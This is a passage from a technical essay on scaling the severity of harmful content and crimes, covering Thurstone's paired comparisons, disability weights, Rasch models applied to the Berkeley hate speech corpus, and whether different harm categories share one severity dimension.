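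If everyone agrees which of two items is worse, the model gives no finite distance between them. In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compare ten crimes. They were unanimous on 16 of the 45 pairs, including murder and manslaughter, and Trynes had to leave those pairs out of the calculation. The largest gap on the finished scale, between murder and rape, could be calculated only because seven people thought rape was worse. If they had agreed with the majority, murder would have had no position on the scale. For similar reasons, Trynes could not complete separate scales for the female students or the male soldiers.

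Larger samples usually contain a few dissenters, but some of them may have made a mistake. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated the Chicago study with American students, and according to Trynes 2% of them rated murder as less serious than receiving stolen goods. The psychologist Ingwer Borg thought this could only be error. Yet if such errors rise from 1% to 2% of answers, the distance between the two crimes on Thurstone's scale shrinks by 0.27 units, slightly more than the whole distance between two items on which people split 60 to 40.

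An even split causes the opposite problem. Suppose half the raters find a racist post far worse than a gory photograph, and the other half find the photograph far worse. Each item is judged worse 50% of the time, so the model puts the two at the same point, although no rater thinks they are close. Thurstone considered it safe to treat a group like a single judge only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items.

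The unit also depends on the group. Trynes's students and soldiers ranked the ten crimes identically, but the students' scale was 6.36 units long from cannabis possession to murder and the soldiers' was 5.72. Trynes, following Coombs, takes the longer scale as a sign that the students agreed more with one another. If the unit were the same for both groups, the longer scale would instead mean that students see murder as further from cannabis possession than soldiers do. The percentages fit either explanation, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to compare distances on the scale across countries.

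### How much a good fit proves

Thurstone's defence was that the percentages were consistent with each other, and this check can reveal some disagreements between raters. Suppose 70% of raters order three items A, B, C from worst to mildest, and the other 30% order them in reverse. Every pair then splits 70 to 30. The model puts A 0.52 units above B and B 0.52 above C, so it predicts that 85% of raters will find A worse than C. Only 70% do, and this misfit reveals the disagreement. But if the two groups are equal in size, every pair splits 50 to 50, and the model puts all three items at the same point and fits the data perfectly despite the disagreement.

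Common measures of fit can also mislead. The Personality Project's documentation for its statistical program, *Thurstone Case V scaling*, includes a demonstration with 100 random rankings of five objects. The fit is "practically perfect", even though the rankings are meaningless. The program compares its errors with the size of the percentages. With random rankings, both the actual and predicted percentages are near 50, so the errors are tiny. A more demanding measure would compare the errors with how far the percentages are from 50.

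Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students compare ten crimes and got an excellent fit. But the individual answers showed that 69% of the averaged data combined answers from distinct subgroups of students, who divided the crimes into sets that they couldn't compare in seriousness. That may mean seriousness has more than one dimension. Borg concluded that Thurstone's and Coombs's scales describe a pattern in the population. A severity scale could therefore fit raters' comparisons well even if few of the raters judge severity that way.

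### Asking the same person again

A more direct way to defend Thurstone's step is to show that individuals waver. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma et al., 2015) asked people in four European countries which of two patients was healthier. About 7% of them got their first pair again as their fifteenth question. They made the same choice 75% of the time when the order was the same and 73% when it was reversed, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. People who picked their usual favourite about 85% of the time would repeat their choice about 75% of the time. So individuals do waver, although some of the changed answers may be due to inattention. For the model to hold, people would also have to change their minds more often about similar conditions than about very different ones, which an overall rate can't show.

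People seem to be more consistent about crimes. Trynes looked for circles, in which someone calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. About 95% of participants had at most one circle among the 120 possible trios of ten crimes. They would have averaged between two and three each if every participant had wavered as much as the group's percentages imply. Trynes had told them to be consistent and let them check their answers, which must have helped. Coombs's students, who compared twice as many crimes, were less consistent. Trynes's participants still split almost evenly over whether rape or manslaughter was worse, and most of that disagreement was probably between people with settled views.

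### Later crime scales

When other researchers repeated the Chicago study, the order of the offences changed. According to Trynes, homicide had overtaken rape by the time of Coombs's study, and the other sex offences had fallen relative to property crime and violence. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) gave 260 American college students the same pairs and definitions in about 1998. The correlation with the 1927 values was 0.51, and bootlegging was the clearest outlier. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, but the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

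Kwan, Ip and Kwan (2000), in *Crime Index With Thurstone's Scaling of Crime Severity*, also used the method in Hong Kong, surveying residents by telephone about 15 types of crime. Murder, rape, drug offences and robbery ranked as the most serious, and theft, snatching, criminal damage and possession of arms as the least. In New Zealand, cannabis possession ranked as the least serious of ten crimes. This is only weak evidence of a cultural difference, because the two drug categories may cover quite different conduct. Kwan and colleagues used their scale values as weights in a crime index like Sellin and Wolfgang's, although paired comparisons alone don't provide the true zero that such an index needs.

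New Zealand's men and women produced very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.96. They agreed on the three most serious crimes and the four least serious, and differed only over the order of kidnapping, aggravated assault and arson. This pattern is common in research on crime seriousness, and it means a list with many extreme items will make agreement look stronger than it is. Trynes describes criminologist Terance Miethe's 1984 reanalysis of ratings from black and white residents in the United States. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 across all offences, but at only 0.67 among property offences.

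### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 171 for 19 offences but 499,500 for 1,000 comments, which is a lot of work for people or language models. Best-worst scaling reduces the work. Raters see four items at a time and pick the worst and the least bad, which settles five of the six pairs among them. In 2021 Rishav Hada and colleagues used this method for Ruddit, a collection of 6,000 English-language Reddit comments scored for offensiveness. A comment's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as the most offensive, minus the share in which they picked it as the least offensive, so scores run from −1 to 1. A comment that raters always pick as the most offensive gets a score of 1, whether it is slightly worse than the comments shown with it or far worse. The spacing of the scores therefore depends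 partly on which other comments are in the collection.

Another approach uses earlier answers to choose each new pair. Webb and Picinali, who study sound quality, tested six ways of choosing pairs on simulated sets of 8, 16 and 32 items, with raters who gave the wrong answer 10 to 40% of the time. Their own method, which pairs items with similar scores so far, recovered the ranking best. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than picking pairs at random. Close pairs are informative because the outcome is uncertain, whereas an analyst learns almost nothing from comparing an insult with a death threat.

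### Scaling the severity of illness

The largest attempt to measure severity through comparisons is in public health. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to death and illness, gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). For its 2010 edition, researchers surveyed 30,230 people in 167 countries. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The researchers analysed the answers with probit regression, which is equivalent to Thurstone's model with equal spreads. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* explains that the 2021 edition still relied on these answers and on the later European ones.

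Comparisons between illnesses show how far apart the illnesses are, but not how far any of them is from full health or death. The researchers therefore also asked people which of two health programmes does more good, one that saves 1,000 people from a quickly fatal disease or one that spares a larger number, say 5,000, from a lifelong condition. This harder question worked badly in the European survey. Raising the number spared from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose that programme by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on respondents' education, and the severity of the condition made little difference. Haagsma and colleagues discarded these answers and converted their results to the 0-to-1 scale by fitting a curve to the 2010 weights.

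*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) instead included "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. These states set the two ends of the scale without the difficult question. But almost everyone will presumably call full health healthier than a serious illness, and Thurstone's method estimates distance least reliably from near-unanimous comparisons.

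Countries agreed closely on the comparisons themselves. Haagsma and colleagues estimated separate values for Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the correlations ranged from 0.86 (Italy and the Netherlands) to 0.94 (Hungary and Italy). In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan. The difficult question failed there too, but their ranking of 226 conditions correlated at 0.88 with the weights from the 2013 edition.

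Even so, the Japanese weight was more than double or less than half the 2013 weight for 55 of the 226 conditions. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the 2013 set. Injuries and loss of sight or hearing generally had higher weights in Japan, while mental illness and addiction had lower ones. The ratios exaggerate some of these differences, because 0.080 and 0.006 are both near the bottom of the scale. Translation may explain other differences. Japanese respondents put a moderate infection at 0.424 and a severe one at 0.242, and Nomura and colleagues suspect that the translated descriptions failed to convey which was worse. The correlation can still be 0.88 because people easily agree about extremes, and the list runs from mild anaemia to untreated spinal injury.

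Correlations between studies that used different methods are often much lower. *Review of disability weight studies* compared the rankings of 12 diseases and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.52 between the 2010 weights and three other sets. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports a correlation of 0.82 between two Indian states, but only 0.10 between the Indian weights and the 2015 global ones. Some of the agreement among the European countries and Japan may therefore arise because their studies used the same descriptions and question. Nomura and colleagues recommend keeping one common set of weights for comparing countries, but think Japan may do better to use its own when deciding how to spend its health budget.

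## Separating the rater's threshold from the item's severity

Paired comparisons avoid the problem of rater thresholds, but most safety datasets consist of labels on a short scale. Analysts can try to estimate each rater's threshold from these labels and correct for it. The method comes from educational testing, where the mark on an essay depends on the essay, the exam question and the examiner. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test answers, estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. For harmful content, the comment or image corresponds to the student, and its severity to the student's ability.

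### Two models for ordered labels

The psychologist Fumiko Samejima published the graded response model in 1969. It gives the probability that an item gets label k or higher:

P(label ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the item's severity, and bₖ is the severity at which half the labels are k or higher. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the probability of a label of k or higher rises around that point. Suppose a is 1 and the cut-offs for labels 1 to 4 are −1, 0, 1 and 2. An item with a severity of 1 gets a 3 or higher in 50% of cases and a 4 in 27%, so it gets exactly 3 in 23%. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026), which applies the model to Parkinson's disease, uses one discrimination value per question and a separate cut-off for each level. The cut-offs must be in increasing order because a label of 3 or higher can't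 be more likely than a label of 2 or higher. *Joint modeling of longitudinal HRQoL data* (2025) builds this condition into its version of the model.

The many-facet Rasch model compares neighbouring labels instead. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch described the original model for tests in 1960, and John Michael Linacre extended it to judges in the late 1980s. If pₖ is the probability of label k,

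log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of label k against label k − 1. On the right, θ is again the item's severity, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's threshold, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from label k − 1 to label k. The difficulty δ is higher for "Does this comment call for killing people?" than for "Is this comment rude?", because an item has to be more severe before raters say yes to the first question. All four terms are in logits, and an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

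Rasch papers call α "rater severity", by analogy with a severe examiner who gives low marks. A rater with a high α therefore finds less hate than other raters, which is easy to get backwards.

Suppose δ and τ are 0, and two raters with thresholds of −1 and +1 judge two items. The table gives the log-odds that each rater, choosing between two neighbouring labels, picks the higher one, with the corresponding probability in brackets.

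| Item's severity | Rater with threshold −1 | Rater with threshold +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) |
| 2 | 3 (0.95) | 1 (0.73) |

The log-odds rise by 1 from the first item to the second for both raters, but the probabilities rise by different amounts because the first rater was already close to certain.

The same thing happens on a full scale from 0 to 4. If the four steps have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the milder item gets an average label of 3.5 from the first rater and 2.0 from the second, while the more severe item gets 3.8 and 2.9. A project that sent the milder item to the first rater and the more severe one to the second would usually rank the milder item as more severe. Subtracting each rater's average label would only partly help, because the first rater's labels are already close to the maximum. The model makes its correction in log-odds, which have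 no upper limit.

### What one threshold per rater leaves out

The equal rise is an assumption of the model, in which α moves a rater's log-odds by the same amount for every item and so can't affect the difference between two items. Suppose the second rater's probability rose only from 0.50 to 0.55 between the two items. The log-odds would rise by 0.2 instead of 1, and no choice of threshold could account for that. If the probability fell to 0.40, this rater would consider the second item milder.

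Thresholds can also depend on whom the content is about. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to label 56 posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. Seven posts mentioned each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to the posts about each group, which gave eight estimates of each rater's tendency to label posts as hateful. This tendency rose by 0.07 logits for each point higher that a rater scored the group's competence on an eight-point scale. The difference between the two ends of the scale is about half a logit, which is small compared with the gap of 2 between the raters above. Earlier raters had also disagreed about these posts, so stereotypes probably had more influence than they would on clear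 cases. Still, a single threshold per rater would average over these differences between groups.

Mishra and colleagues took the image set that includes the man under red paint and compared crowd raters' labels, from 0 to 4, with a reference, the yes-or-no verdicts of raters trained on a policy. Groups of East Asian and Latinx raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups, but a higher label from them was a less reliable sign of a violation. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that broke the policy didn't rise consistently between labels 1 and 3. Subtracting a constant can't correct labels that don't rise consistently with the reference. Which group stands out depends on the reference, though. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead, Black raters' labels matched it least.

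### A dataset built around the model

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, designed a dataset for the many-facet model. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method and first results. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished dataset, for which 11,143 crowd workers in the United States labelled 50,070 comments.

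The team collected the comments, which are mainly in English, from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. Hate speech makes up perhaps 1% of online comments or less, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. The team trained models on 4,000 labelled comments to predict how hateful a comment was and whether it mentioned an identity group, then oversampled hateful comments and comments likely to be supportive.

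Raters answered questions about each comment rather than grading its severity directly. They first marked whether the comment was about people of a particular race, religion, gender or similar group, and if so, answered questions about how it treated them. Otherwise, they skipped most of the questions. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table gives Kennedy and colleagues' estimate of each question's difficulty, and the number of possible answers Sachdeva and colleagues kept after merging some.

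| Question about the comment | Difficulty in logits | Answers before and after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 | 5, 5 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 | 5, 5 |
| Attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 5, 4 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 5, 4 |
| Calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 5, 2 |
| Dehumanises | 0.61 | 5, 2 |
| Humiliates | 0.63 | 5, 3 |
| Is hate speech | 0.86 | 3, 2 |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 5, 2 |
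| Calls for mass killing | 3.11 | 5, 2 |

The order is close to what the team expected before it had any data, which is some evidence that raters understood the questions as intended. The distances between questions can be converted to odds ratios. Violence and mass killing are 0.89 logits apart, so for any comment and any rater, the odds of a yes should be about 2.4 times as high on the violence question as on the mass killing question.

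One comment about attacking disabled people happens to fit this well. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) report in *Rating the Raters* that about 88% of human raters found it violent and 75% found it genocidal. The odds are 7.3 and 3, a ratio of 2.4. A single comment can illustrate the model but not test it, which would require checking for the same ratio across thousands of comments.

### Why raters have to share items

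If one rater's labels average 3 and another's average 1, the first rater may have a lower threshold or may have received more severe comments. If the two raters have no comments in common, we can't tell which from their labels. Adding 2 to the first rater's threshold and to the severity of every comment that rater labeled would leave the model's predictions unchanged, because severity and threshold enter the equation only as the difference θ − α.

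Two raters' thresholds can be compared if the raters scored some of the same items, or if a chain of other raters with shared items connects them. The Berkeley team sent each comment to four raters and mixed the batches to create these chains. Each rater got 20 new comments and six from a reference set that the team had chosen to represent different levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide, so nobody saw only mild comments or only extreme ones. In the network of raters and comments, any two points were at most six links apart, and 3.6 on average.

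Analysts can link two separately fitted scales in a similar way. To compare the human scale with one fitted to language models' ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol shifted one scale by a constant so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. They could then compare the distances between the other questions. If the two groups of raters understand the sentiment question differently, however, the shift moves every other question by the wrong amount.

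### Raters who do not fit

Once the model has estimated everybody's thresholds, it predicts an average label, E, and a variance for each rating. The infit mean square compares a rater's actual labels, x, with those predictions:

infit = Σ(x − E)² / ΣVar(x)

The expected value of infit is 1. For example, the rater with a threshold of +1 gives labels that average 2.0 for the milder item above, with a variance of 0.92. If this rater alternated between 0 and 4 on such items, every label would be 2 away from the prediction, and the infit would be 4 / 0.92, or 4.3. If the label were 2 every time, the infit would be 0. High values indicate erratic labels, and very low values suggest that a rater favours particular answers. An unusually high or low threshold does not worsen a rater's infit, provided the rater applies it consistently.

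Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also excluded anyone who marked an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments, since the six reference comments that did target a group already made up 23% of each batch. These two rules removed 24% of the raters and left 8,472. Further filters removed people who skipped too many questions about themselves, finished too quickly, seemed to be outside the United States, or had extreme thresholds, which left 7,619 of the original 11,143 raters (68%). Sachdeva and colleagues instead report 8,472 raters after filtering, and Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 7,912. Both give 39,565 comments, about a fifth fewer than the team collected.

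### Labels that nobody needs

The model can also show when an answer doesn't work as a separate level. Suppose a question has three answers and the steps between them have difficulties of −1 and 1. An item in the middle, where θ − δ − α is 0, gets the lowest answer with probability 0.21, the middle one with 0.58 and the highest with 0.21. If the difficulties are instead 1 and −1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The middle answer is then not the most likely at any level of severity, because raters tend to jump straight from the lowest answer to the highest.

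Rasch analysts call such steps disordered and usually merge the answers involved. Disorder may only mean that few raters choose "neither agree nor disagree" when a comment either calls for killing people or doesn't. It doesn't mean that raters give higher labels to milder items. The graded response model can't show disorder, because its cut-offs are always in order, however rarely raters choose the label between them.

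A question's steps can be out of order even when agreement is high. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the original questions to nine language models, the models' answers to the violence question agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but its steps were out of order.

The Berkeley team merged answer options on eight of the ten questions and reduced five of them to yes or no. Agreement between human raters then rose on all the merged questions, most on inferiority, dehumanisation and violence. Some of that gain is automatic, because a rater who answers "agree" no longer counts as disagreeing with one who answers "strongly agree".

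Merging the answer options made the scale less precise at the severe end. In a Rasch model, if a rater answers all ten questions, the total of the answers contains all the information those answers provide about the comment's severity. With the first answer to each question counted as 0, merging reduced the maximum total from 38 to 21. Sentiment and disrespect account for 8 of the 21 points, while violence and mass killing account for one each. The scale therefore distinguishes more finely among rude comments than among threats, although moderators probably care more about ranking threats correctly.

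### Fitting the model or fitting the data

When a model fits badly, most statisticians look for a better one. For example, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) rejects the Rasch model for estimating AI models' safety from their responses to test prompts, because some prompts separate safe from unsafe models much more sharply than others. It instead uses a two-parameter model, which gives each prompt its own discrimination parameter.

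Rasch's followers start with the model instead of the data. Sachdeva and colleagues write that one must obtain data "that fits a proposed model, rather than proposing a model to suit the data." If the answers to a question don't fit the model, the researcher should rewrite or drop the question and keep the model.

The reason for this strictness appears when one rater answers the same question about two comments. In the Rasch model, the difference between the two log-odds is

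(θ₁ − δ − α − τₖ) − (θ₂ − δ − α − τₖ) = θ₁ − θ₂

The rater and the question cancel out when two comments are compared, so any rater and any question should give the same distance between the two comments, apart from random error. If each question has its own discrimination, a, the difference is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on the question. Which question is more likely to get a yes can also change with the comment's severity. If two questions have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2 and 0.5, the first is more likely to get a yes for a comment at severity 1, and the second is more likely to get one for a comment at −1. Kennedy and colleagues rejected the graded response model for this reason.

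For the ten hate speech questions, the choice mattered little. Kennedy and colleagues also estimated what each question's discrimination would have been, and the values ranged only from 0.87 to 1.12. The questions' infit values ranged from 0.85 to 1.10, well within the usual limits of 0.7 and 1.3.

The team calculated those figures after removing raters and merging answers over four rounds of fitting, so one could object that removing poorly fitting raters created the agreement. Suppose a tenth of raters think threats are worse than slurs and everybody else thinks the opposite. The majority largely determines the estimated severities, so the minority's labels repeatedly differ from the model's predictions and their infit rises. If the analyst removes those raters, the rest fit a single scale very well, but removing them also removes the evidence of a second scale.

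In the Berkeley data, many of the excluded raters were probably careless rather than dissenting. Raters clustered around two rates of marking an identity group, 73% of comments, which was close to what the team expected, and 4%. Marking no group let people skip most of the questions and earn the same $7 in less time. The infit limits were also fairly loose. Excluding raters with extreme thresholds is harder to defend, since the model exists to correct for thresholds. One could test whether the excluded raters were dissenters by checking whether they agreed with one another about which comments were worse, as dissenters with a shared view would and people clicking at random wouldn't.

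More flexible models have the same problem. If a model gives each rater a discrimination value, raters who order items differently from the majority get values near zero, so their labels hardly affect the estimates. Mishra and colleagues object to any model that puts all raters on a common scale, whether Rasch or graded response, for "reducing pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error".

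How serious this is depends on the raters' instructions. In guideline-based labelling, a bad infit is a good reason to retrain the rater or check the guidelines, but in perception-based labelling the rater may hold a considered minority opinion. The Berkeley questions fall between the two. They ask about specific features, such as whether a comment calls for violence, but leave raters to decide what counts as humiliating.

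### How precise the scale is

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' severities, which means that, if their model is right, 94% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between comments rather than error. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on individual answers, was below 0.5 on every question before the merging. The severity estimates can be reliable despite this because each one combines up to 40 answers from four raters and corrects for the raters' thresholds. The thresholds also had a reliability of 0.94, which is good evidence that raters differ in strictness by more than chance.

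The reliability figure for comments is probably too high. The team deliberately chose comments that ranged from support to calls for genocide, and a wide range makes any scale look more reliable. The model also treats one rater's ten answers about a comment as separate pieces of evidence, although someone who misses a joke will probably miss it on all ten questions. It also assumes that the four raters' judgements of a comment are independent after accounting for the comment's severity and the raters' thresholds. Kennedy and colleagues plan to add the rater bundle model, which relaxes this second assumption, and expect it to estimate reliability more accurately.

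Even with a reliability of 0.94, small differences between scores are uncertain. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2, which implies a typical error of about half a logit for an ordinary comment. Among the team's examples, a hostile demand that immigrants learn the language scored 1.18 and a comparison of an ethnic group to cockroaches scored 1.51. A threat to hang someone scored 2.55, and a demand to deport or kill a whole group scored 2.69. The gap within each pair is smaller than the typical error. Average scores for the reference comments rose from level to level as the team had predicted, but hostility was barely distinguishable from dehumanisation, and violence from genocide. Kennedy and colleagues considered merging the levels in each pair.

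The size of a logit also depends on the raters. As with Thurstone's unit, comments end up closer together when people label more erratically, so removing erratic raters tends to stretch the scale. Even when the model fits well, the spacing of the comments still depends on the shape of its curve.

Some projects correct for raters' thresholds but still choose the spacing between severity levels themselves. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,986 claims from AI-written answers on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong, with three raters per claim. Agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.46, so Kartáč and colleagues replaced simple averages with estimates from the partial credit model, a close relative of the many-facet model. To calculate how much of an answer's potential harm lacks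 support in the cited sources, they then raise each harm score to the power 2.426, chosen so that claims at level 5 carry half the total weight if all five levels are equally common. One claim at level 5 therefore counts as much as about 50 claims at level 1, a ratio that reflects a judgement about priorities and can't be tested against the raters' labels.

### Whose scale it is

The Berkeley scale shows that American crowd workers' answers to ten questions about English comments can be combined into one score that corrects for each worker's strictness. The analysts first had to remove about a third of the workers and merge many of the answers. More than 80% of the raters were white and 42% were Christian, and the team based its list of protected groups on US hate crime law. One threshold per rater may be too simple even within this population, because Sachdeva and colleagues found in a further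 analysis of the corpus that raters were more likely to see elements of hate in comments about their own groups.

Kennedy and colleagues say that extending the scale even to Britain or Canada would require a broader theory of hate speech, because culture and the position of vulnerable groups vary. Statistics alone can't put raters from a second country on the same scale. An analyst would also need shared items, perhaps the reference comments in translation, and would have to assume that those items are equally severe in both places. If they aren't, the model will treat the difference in severity as a difference in the raters' thresholds and subtract it.

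## Whether hate, violence and sexual content lie on one dimension

The ten questions behind the Berkeley scale are all about hate speech. Moderation systems usually grade violence and sexual content too, and use the same numbers for each. On *FlexGuard*'s scale from 0 to 100, for instance, a platform that sets the cut-off at 40 applies it to every kind of harm. This could rest on any of three claims:

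- Each category has its own severity dimension, so raters can put violent images in order, and sexual images too.
- One dimension runs through all the categories, so raters can also order violent images against sexual ones.
- Equal labels mean equal severity, so a 3 for violence is as bad as a 3 for sexual content.

Raters could all agree on the order of three violent images (a shove, a stabbing and a beheading) and on the order of three sexual ones (a couple in underwear, a nude and explicit sex), but still disagree about how the two sets compare. If half of them find the explicit sex worse than the stabbing and the other half find it milder, each category has its own dimension, but no single order of the six images fits every rater.

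Now suppose everyone agrees on one order, from mildest to worst: underwear, shove, nude, explicit sex, stabbing, beheading. All six then lie on one dimension. But if the project numbers the sexual and violent items separately from 1 to 3, explicit sex gets a 3 and the stabbing gets a 2, although everyone thinks the stabbing is worse. The same could happen with *BingoGuard*, because Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each topic. Only comparisons across topics could show that the same level is equally severe in each.

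Even a single category, such as violence, may need more than one dimension. *White Paper -- Objectionable Online Content* (2021) describes severity as a single continuous dimension, but also discusses how films present violence. War films are often very graphic but show that violence has terrible consequences. Superhero films may show less blood but make violence look justified and free of consequences, which the paper describes as riskier. A war film would therefore rank above a superhero film on gore but below it on glamour.

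### How to look for a second dimension

If severity has one dimension and each rater has one threshold, raters differ only in how strict they are. Someone who grades sexual images higher than most people should then grade violent images higher too. Factor analysis tests this by correlating the ratings of every pair of items across raters, then looking for a few underlying differences among raters, or factors, that would produce those correlations. If ratings of sexual images correlate strongly with one another but hardly at all with ratings of violent images, raters have two kinds of strictness. Some raters will then disagree about which of two images is worse, even after a correction for overall strictness.

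An analyst can also fit a one-dimensional model and examine the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted ratings. These should be random if one dimension is enough. If raters who grade one sexual image higher than predicted tend to do the same with other sexual images, those images have something in common that the model doesn't capture.

A third method, unfolding, places raters and items on the same map. The closer a rater is to an item, the less severe that rater finds it. The analyst tries maps with one, two or more dimensions and checks how much each extra dimension improves the match between distances and ratings.

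The results of all these methods depend on which items are chosen. If the sexual images are all underwear adverts and the violent ones all show killings, every rater will rank the killings higher. A single ranking then fits the data perfectly, even if the same raters would disagree about a nude and a fistfight. Items that nearly everybody gives the top label are also uninformative, because their ratings hardly vary.

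### A shared map of offences

Borg found in 1988 that an excellent fit could hide subgroups who judged crimes differently. In *The perceived seriousness of crimes* (2022), Borg, Hermann and Bilsky used unfolding to model each person's answers individually. Their survey data included complete answers from 1,648 people in the German city of Pforzheim, 2,446 in Mannheim and 2,157 in Heidelberg. People rated 13 or 14 offences, such as fare-dodging, smoking cannabis, tax fraud and assault, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("very bad").

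The model treats each rating as a distance. If person i has coordinates (xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂) and offence j has coordinates (xⱼ₁, xⱼ₂), the predicted rating is

dᵢⱼ = √[(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + (xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)²]

A computer moves all the points until the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Everyone shares the same map of offences, and people differ only in their positions on it.

The offences fell almost on a straight line, with cannabis at one end and indecent touching at the other. People stood at different distances to the side of this line. If cannabis and robbery are 4 units apart, someone 3 units from cannabis, at a right angle to the line, is 5 units from robbery, and someone 5.5 units out in the same direction is 6.8 from robbery. The second person, being further from both offences, rates both as worse and sees less difference between them. In Pforzheim, older people and those who valued tradition,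 conformity and security tended to stand further from the line (both correlations were about 0.29), while gender made almost no difference.

The second of the map's two dimensions mainly describes how strict people are and how much their ratings bunch together near the top, so it does not seem to be another kind of severity. A Rasch model with one severity per offence and one threshold per person would also predict this bunching, because strict raters run out of higher labels.

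The map fit the ratings well, partly because the ratings varied so little. Borg and colleagues measured the fit with a statistic called Stress, which is 0 for a perfect map, and got 0.105 in Pforzheim. When they scrambled the ratings 500 times, Stress averaged 0.161. The real ratings clearly fit better than chance, but even the scrambled ones fit fairly well. Twelve of the 14 offences had average ratings above 6, and 16% of people gave every offence the same rating, nearly always a 7.

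The surveys also left out murder, rape and arson, because the researchers expected almost everyone to give them the top rating. Borg and colleagues warn that a wider range of offences, or more detailed descriptions, might need a more complicated map. Their own data show signs of this. Fare-dodging and tax fraud accounted for 19% and 14% of the model's error, when an equal share for each offence would be 7%. One group whose ratings fitted badly differed from the map only in considering all property offences less serious. If more people had answered like this, a single line of offences would have fitted the data much worse.

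### Six kinds of seriousness

Gottfredson's 162 offences had a much wider range. He estimated that about half of the variation in his students' judgements reflected agreement on how serious the offences were. To study the rest, he ran a factor analysis on correlations, which leave out each offence's average rating and reflect only how people differ. Six factors explained 44% of this variation. He also split the students randomly into two groups and found the same six factors in each.

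| Factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vice and victimless offences | Prostitution, gambling, using marijuana, indecent exposure |
| Bodily harm | Stabbing, kidnapping, sexual assault |
| Property loss | Burglary, shoplifting, vandalism |
| Offences against the social order | Refusing to hire someone because of race, polluting the water supply |
| Fraud and deception | Impersonating a police officer, using a forged prescription |
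| Serious drug offences | Selling heroin, smuggling drugs |

These factors do not match the usual moderation categories. Sexual assault is grouped with stabbing, prostitution and indecent exposure with gambling, and racial discrimination with pollution and corrupt officials. American students judged these offences around 1980, so images and comments today may group differently, but a category such as "sexual content" could easily contain two kinds of item that raters judge by different standards.

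Raters' strictness about vice correlated at only 0.26 with their strictness about bodily harm. Both scores were highly reliable, so measurement error can't explain the low correlation. A single threshold per rater would therefore correct poorly for strictness in at least one of the two areas.

Gottfredson then compared the students with police officers, prison guards, parole and probation officers, inmates, and a group of judges and lawyers. The inmates considered vice offences more serious than the judges and lawyers did (a total score of −24.8 against −41.7, where higher is more serious), but considered bodily harm less serious (14.6 against 19.6). The groups were small and made up of volunteers, but if the pattern is real, adding a constant to one group's ratings could not remove the difference, because the constant would have to be positive for one kind of offence and negative for the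 other.

The German and American results are compatible, because people can largely agree on how to rank offences and still disagree consistently about entire kinds of offence. Borg and colleagues modelled whole ratings, which mostly reflect what people agree on, while Gottfredson's factors describe only how people disagree.

Gottfredson compares seriousness to the "bigness" of sticks. People would agree fairly well about which sticks are big, but hesitate between a short, heavy stick and a long, light one. His scale gives similar scores to selling heroin (1.000), hitting someone with a blunt instrument (1.004) and refusing to sell a house to someone because of race (0.963), but people rate them as serious for different reasons.

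### Why seriousness does not add up

Sellin and Wolfgang calculated the seriousness of a crime by adding up the scores of its parts, such as an injury and a stolen sum. Gottfredson (1981), in *Describing Probation Populations*, rejects this on the basis of experiments with Kathy Young and William Laufer, in which people judged offences involving different amounts of money. For each type of offence, the results followed an equation of the form

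log y = b + a log x

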